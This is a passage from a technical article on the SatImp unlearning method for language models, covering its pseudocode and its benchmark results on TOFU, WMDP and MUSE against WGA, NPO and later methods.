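SatImp needs no reference model, assistant model or labels, because it reads p from the same forward pass that produces the loss. One step with a retain term looks like this:

```
input: forget_batch, retain_batch, beta1, beta2, lambda

# Forget term
logp = log-probability of each correct answer token in forget_batch
p    = stop_gradient(exp(logp))
w    = p^beta1 * (1 - p)^beta2
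forget_loss = sum(w * logp) / number of answers in forget_batch

# Retain term
logp_r = log-probability of each correct answer token in retain_batch
retain_loss = -sum(logp_r) / number of answers in retain_batch

# Update
loss = forget_loss + lambda * retain_loss
take one gradient-descent step on loss
```

Unlike the entropy method of Koh and colleagues, the code does not rescale the weights to a fixed total, which would preserve the overall scale of the forget term. Rescaling would remove SatImp's small-weight problem, but it would undo much of the saturation, because an answer the model had completely forgotten would get as much total weight as one it still remembered.

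In Yang and colleagues' repository, the script `forget_sat.py` runs the method when the user sets `forget_loss=satimp`. The option names are easy to confuse because `hyper_param` sets β1 and `beta` sets β2. The repository also includes the hand labels for TOFU.

SatImp is also available, alongside WGA, in locuslab's *open-unlearning* (2024), the code repository for OpenUnlearning. Dorna and colleagues explain that a new method in this framework usually consists of a Python class with its own loss function and a configuration file with its settings. This lets researchers run SatImp and other methods on the same models, data and metrics. The repository's baseline scripts use untuned default settings, but locuslab encourages users to tune their methods before adding results to its leaderboard. For SatImp, this means tuning λ and the two exponents together, since all three affect the balance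 between forgetting and retention.

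## How SatImp performs in its authors' tests and in others'

Yang and colleagues compared SatImp with earlier methods on TOFU, WMDP and MUSE, where it usually ranked near the top. Other groups have since used SatImp as a baseline for their own methods, and it has often done much worse in their tests.

### TOFU with a retain term

In their main comparison, Yang and colleagues use a retain term with every method. Each cell below shows extraction strength (ES) on the retain data, then on the forget data. SatImp uses exponents of 5 and 1.

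| Model and task | NPO | SimNPO | WGA | SatImp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5, 1% | 0.4514/0.0583 | 0.5557/0.1397 | 0.5835/0.0494 | 0.6079/0.0464 |
| Phi-1.5, 5% | 0.3936/0.0787 | 0.4983/0.1290 | 0.5219/0.0374 | 0.5410/0.0427 |
| Phi-1.5, 10% | 0.4693/0.0990 | 0.4697/0.1216 | 0.4655/0.0282 | 0.4706/0.0407 |
| Llama-2-7B, 1% | 0.6692/0.1064 | 0.7835/0.2869 | 0.7603/0.0545 | 0.8034/0.0579 |
| Llama-2-7B, 5% | 0.5791/0.1090 | 0.6761/0.2015 | 0.6649/0.0002 | 0.6884/0.0027 |
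| Llama-2-7B, 10% | 0.6420/0.0954 | 0.6010/0.1698 | 0.6471/0.0033 | 0.6669/0.0148 |

SatImp beats NPO and SimNPO on both scores in all six settings. It also retains more than WGA in all six, but WGA forgets more in five. Preference optimization, which trains the model to answer "I don't know", is the only method that retains more than SatImp in any setting. On the 10% task with Phi-1.5, it reaches a retain ES of 0.5426, but its forget ES is 0.4993, so the model can still reproduce much of the forget set.

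SatImp also has the highest model utility in every setting, tied with WGA in one. The margins are small. On the 10% task with Llama-2-7B, for example, SatImp scores 0.6315 and WGA scores 0.6299.

On that same task, however, SatImp's forget quality is 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸, compared with 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ before any unlearning. By this test, unlearning brought the model no closer to one that never saw the forget set. The low forget ES shows that the model did forget, so Yang and colleagues conclude that SatImp went further than retraining would have, which is a success if the goal is full removal but a failure if it is influence removal.

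### The exponent in the WGA baseline

How SatImp compares with WGA depends on WGA's exponent, which Yang and colleagues give as 2. Their WGA scores for Phi-1.5 do match the β = 2 results in their SimSat experiment, which uses the same formula. The Llama-2-7B scores, however, match the β = 1 results to four decimal places on all three tasks. This table adds the Llama-2-7B results for the stated exponent:

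| Task | WGA, β = 1 (as reported) | WGA, β = 2 | SatImp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7603/0.0545 | 0.8049/0.0681 | 0.8034/0.0579 |
| 5% | 0.6649/0.0002 | 0.6630/0.0010 | 0.6884/0.0027 |
| 10% | 0.6471/0.0033 | 0.6732/0.0018 | 0.6669/0.0148 |

With β = 2, WGA scores better than SatImp on both forgetting and retention on the 10% task. On the 1% task, the two methods retain about equally well, and SatImp forgets slightly more. SatImp retains clearly more only on the 5% task, where WGA's retention score did not exceed 0.6771 with any exponent from 0.01 to 5.

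The tables give one value per metric for each setting, so some of the smaller gaps may be noise. On Phi-1.5, where the exponent is as stated, SatImp does best on the 1% task, beating WGA on both metrics whether WGA's exponent is 2 or 3.

### TOFU without a retain term

Without a retain term, SatImp works only on the 1% task. With Llama-2-7B, it had a retain ES of 0.6529 and a forget ES of 0.0583 on that task. Plain gradient ascent (GA) had the same forget ES but a retain ES of only 0.3957. WGA forgot more than SatImp but retained less, with a retain ES of 0.4801 and a forget ES of 0.0186. With Phi-1.5, SatImp had a retain ES of 0.3110 and a forget ES of 0.0767, retaining more than GA, WGA and NPO but forgetting less than all three.

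On the 5% and 10% tasks, both models collapsed under SatImp, with model utility at zero in all four cases. SatImp's best result was 0.0080/0.0057, for Llama-2-7B on the 5% task. The models also collapsed under GA and WGA. NPO did less damage. With Llama-2-7B on the 5% task, it kept a model utility of 0.3925, though its retain ES was only 0.1067.

The optimiser may explain why this collapse happens even though SatImp gives almost no weight to tokens that the model has forgotten. Adam, for example, largely cancels the overall size of the gradient. A retain loss would keep supplying gradients of normal size, but without one, tiny weights may not stop training. The damage also has more time to build up on the larger tasks, which run for about 60 and 125 updates, compared with about a dozen for the 1% task.

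### WMDP

For WMDP, Yang and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B for 125 steps. Without a retain term, SatImp cut accuracy on the biology questions from 0.6462 to 0.2470 and on the cyber-security questions from 0.3924 to 0.2456. They call this exceptional unlearning performance, but accuracy on MMLU's general questions also fell, from 0.5853 to 0.3197. Guessing gives about 0.25, so the model lost roughly four-fifths of its margin over chance on MMLU.

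The results are much better with a retain term. The table includes representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which pushes the model's internal state on hazardous text towards a random vector.

| Method | MMLU | Biology | Cyber-security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.5853 | 0.6462 | 0.3924 |
| RMU | 0.5523 | 0.3493 | 0.3578 |
| SatImp | 0.5391 | 0.2598 | 0.2815 |
| WGA | 0.4806 | 0.2590 | 0.2989 |
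| SimNPO | 0.4453 | 0.2617 | 0.3163 |
| NPO | 0.4434 | 0.2647 | 0.3067 |
| GD | 0.4265 | 0.2739 | 0.2657 |

This is SatImp's strongest result. It brings biology accuracy close to chance, as WGA does, but keeps almost six more percentage points on MMLU. RMU keeps slightly more general ability than SatImp but leaves much more of the hazardous knowledge in place. (The accompanying text credits SatImp with the best utility, but in the table RMU has the higher MMLU score.)

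Yang and colleagues did not tune the methods for WMDP. They reused the TOFU settings, and for RMU they used the settings from the paper that proposed it, so tuning could change the ranking. They also describe the WMDP retain set as coming from MMLU. If they trained on MMLU questions, the MMLU scores would overstate how much general ability the models keep, although this would raise the scores of every method with a retain term.

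### MUSE

On MUSE, Yang and colleagues trained each method for ten epochs, saved the model after each, and chose among the ten mainly by privacy leakage. All scores here are multiplied by 100. Without a retain term, SatImp's privacy leakage was 7.2 on Books and 13.6 on News, fairly close to the ideal of zero. Verbatim and knowledge memorization were zero on both parts, but so was utility. Good privacy is of little use here because the model could no longer answer questions about the retain set.

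With a retain term, the results were:

| Part and method | Verbatim memorization | Knowledge memorization | Privacy leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, GD | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.7 | 8.9 |
| Books, SimNPO | 15.5 | 35.9 | −35.1 | 45.1 |
| Books, WGA | 0.0 | 0.0 | −25.3 | 36.7 |
| Books, SatImp | 0.0 | 0.0 | −21.1 | 37.9 |
| News, GD | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| News, SimNPO | 35.0 | 45.9 | −99.4 | 35.7 |
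| News, WGA | 1.9 | 0.0 | 97.5 | 35.5 |
| News, SatImp | 7.7 | 0.0 | 50.5 | 36.1 |

SatImp has slightly higher utility than WGA on both parts. On News, SatImp has about half of WGA's privacy leakage, though still far from zero, and leaves a little more verbatim memorization. SimNPO keeps more utility on Books but leaves much of the forget set in the model.

### Later tests on Llama 3 models

Later papers mostly test newer models, with 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters, from the OpenUnlearning framework. Luong and Chen (2026) report SatImp's worst results in *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead*. Their method, SHIFT, moves the model partway back to its pre-fine-tuning weights, briefly retrains it on the retain set, and uses the resulting change in its predictions to guide unlearning.

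They ran eleven other methods with OpenUnlearning's default settings, once each, on all three TOFU tasks. For each method they measured how far the unlearned model was from a retrained one on four forget-set scores, including ES and word overlap. SatImp had the largest average distance, 0.441, compared with 0.141 for WGA, 0.071 for NPO and 0.019 for SHIFT.

This measure reflects the goal of influence removal, but SatImp would also have failed if the goal were full removal, because it barely changed the model. Luong and Chen combine four measures of forgetting into a score that rises as the model forgets. On the 5% task with the 1B model, the score was 0.086 before unlearning, 0.100 after SatImp and 0.577 for the retrained model.

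Two other groups tested SatImp together with add-ons meant to protect the retain set. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, propose GU, which removes from each forgetting update the part that would change the retain loss. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, instead correct the finished model, by shrinking the weight changes that most disturb its processing of retained text. The table gives their results for SatImp and WGA without either add-on:

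| Model and task | SatImp, GU tests | SatImp, SAGE tests | WGA, SAGE tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, 1% | 0.7926/0.7171 | 0.847/0.348 | 0.841/0.206 |
| 3B, 5% | 0.6147/0.6210 | 0.537/0.091 | 0.623/0.033 |
| 3B, 10% | 0.5739/0.5426 | 0.462/0.048 | 0.633/0.036 |
| 8B, 1% | 0.9505/0.9037 | 0.950/0.461 | 0.946/0.124 |
| 8B, 5% | 0.7967/0.7391 | 0.690/0.117 | 0.614/0.033 |
| 8B, 10% | 0.6794/0.6436 | 0.578/0.046 | 0.537/0.033 |

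In the GU tests, the model forgot little after SatImp. The 8B model's forget ES was about 0.98 before unlearning and 0.9037 after SatImp on the 1% task. Adding GU lowered it to 0.7251 on the 1% task and from 0.6436 to 0.4360 on the 10% task, but the model could still reproduce a large part of the forget set.

Zhou and colleagues found the same weakness on the other benchmarks. On the Books part of MUSE, SatImp lowered forget ES only from 0.92 to 0.77. On WMDP's cyber-security questions, accuracy fell by about 3 points, from 0.4453 to 0.4177. Yang and colleagues had reported an 11-point drop for the same model.

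The SAGE tests are more favourable to SatImp. WGA forgot more in all nine combinations of model and task, but SatImp retained more in four of them, including all three with the 8B model. On the 1B model, WGA did better on both scores in every task. SatImp's best case was the 8B model on the 10% task, where its privacy leakage was 5.66 in absolute value, compared with 57.99 for WGA. Applying SAGE to that model then raised its retain ES from 0.578 to 0.736 without reducing forgetting.

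### Why the results differ

Test conditions matter a great deal, as the last row of the table shows: the same method on the same model and task left a forget ES of 0.6436 in one paper and 0.046 in another. All of these groups were presenting their own methods, so they had little reason to tune SatImp. Luong and Chen, for instance, chose SHIFT's settings on one TOFU task and left the other methods at their defaults.

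Luong and Chen's tests are the closest to the original ones because several settings match. Both groups used exponents of 5 and 1, and Luong and Chen used the same learning rate, 0.00001, that Yang and colleagues used for Llama-2-7B. They trained for twice as many epochs but with batches twice as large, so the number of updates was about the same. These settings therefore can't explain why SatImp caused so little forgetting in Luong and Chen's tests.

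A more likely cause is the coefficient on the forget loss. OpenUnlearning's default is 0.1 for SatImp and 1 for WGA, with a retain coefficient of 1 for both. SatImp's formula already gives strongly memorised tokens very small weights, and the coefficient reduces their effect a further tenfold. For a token with p = 0.99, SatImp's push is then about a thousandth of WGA's with β = 1, the exponent Luong and Chen used. Raising the coefficient to 1 and leaving everything else unchanged would test this directly.

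Doubling the learning rate did not make up for this. When Luong and Chen tried it on the 5% task with the 1B model, SatImp's forget ES on half of the forgotten authors was 0.592, compared with 0.684 before unlearning. WGA's was 0.062, almost the same as the retrained model's 0.060.

Stronger memorisation probably contributes as well. In the SAGE tests on the 1% task, SatImp's forget ES rose from 0.206 to 0.348 to 0.461 as the models grew, and the larger models had also memorised the forget set more thoroughly. WGA's forget ES did not rise steadily with model size. On the 10% task, which allows about ten times as many updates, SatImp's forget ES was below 0.06 on all three models. These results are consistent with SatImp starting slowly on memorised tokens but catching up given enough updates.

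A weak forget term explains only part of this result. In the GU tests on the 10% task, SatImp lowered the 8B model's retain ES from 0.9463 to 0.6794, almost as much as its forget ES fell. If the forget term had only been too weak, retain ES should have stayed near its starting value. WGA did similar damage to retain ES in that test, lowering it to 0.6560, but achieved far more forgetting, with a forget ES of 0.0339.

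Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBURN*, a different group from SatImp's authors, propose a token weight without the slow start:

w = β · p^β / (p^β + (1 − p)^β).

With β = 1, this weight is p, the same as in WGA with an exponent of 1. For any positive β, it increases with p up to p = 1. It therefore stays large on memorised tokens, unlike SatImp's weight, but it does not favour the less predictable ones, which SatImp's weight is meant to do.

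Even without these differences, results at one default setting would be a poor way to rank unlearning methods. Luong and Chen tested six other methods, including WGA, at five learning rates on the 5% task with the 1B model. They measured privacy leakage on a scale where −100 is roughly the score before unlearning, zero matches the retrained model, and positive values mean over-forgetting. WGA scored −94 at the default learning rate, −28 at twice the default and +54 at five times the default. They argue that such methods, including SatImp, have no built-in target, so the amount of training determines how much the model forgets.

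Yang and colleagues acknowledge that SatImp, like earlier methods, is sensitive to its parameters. They say that fixing this may require a new mechanism and a better understanding of the limits of reweighting.
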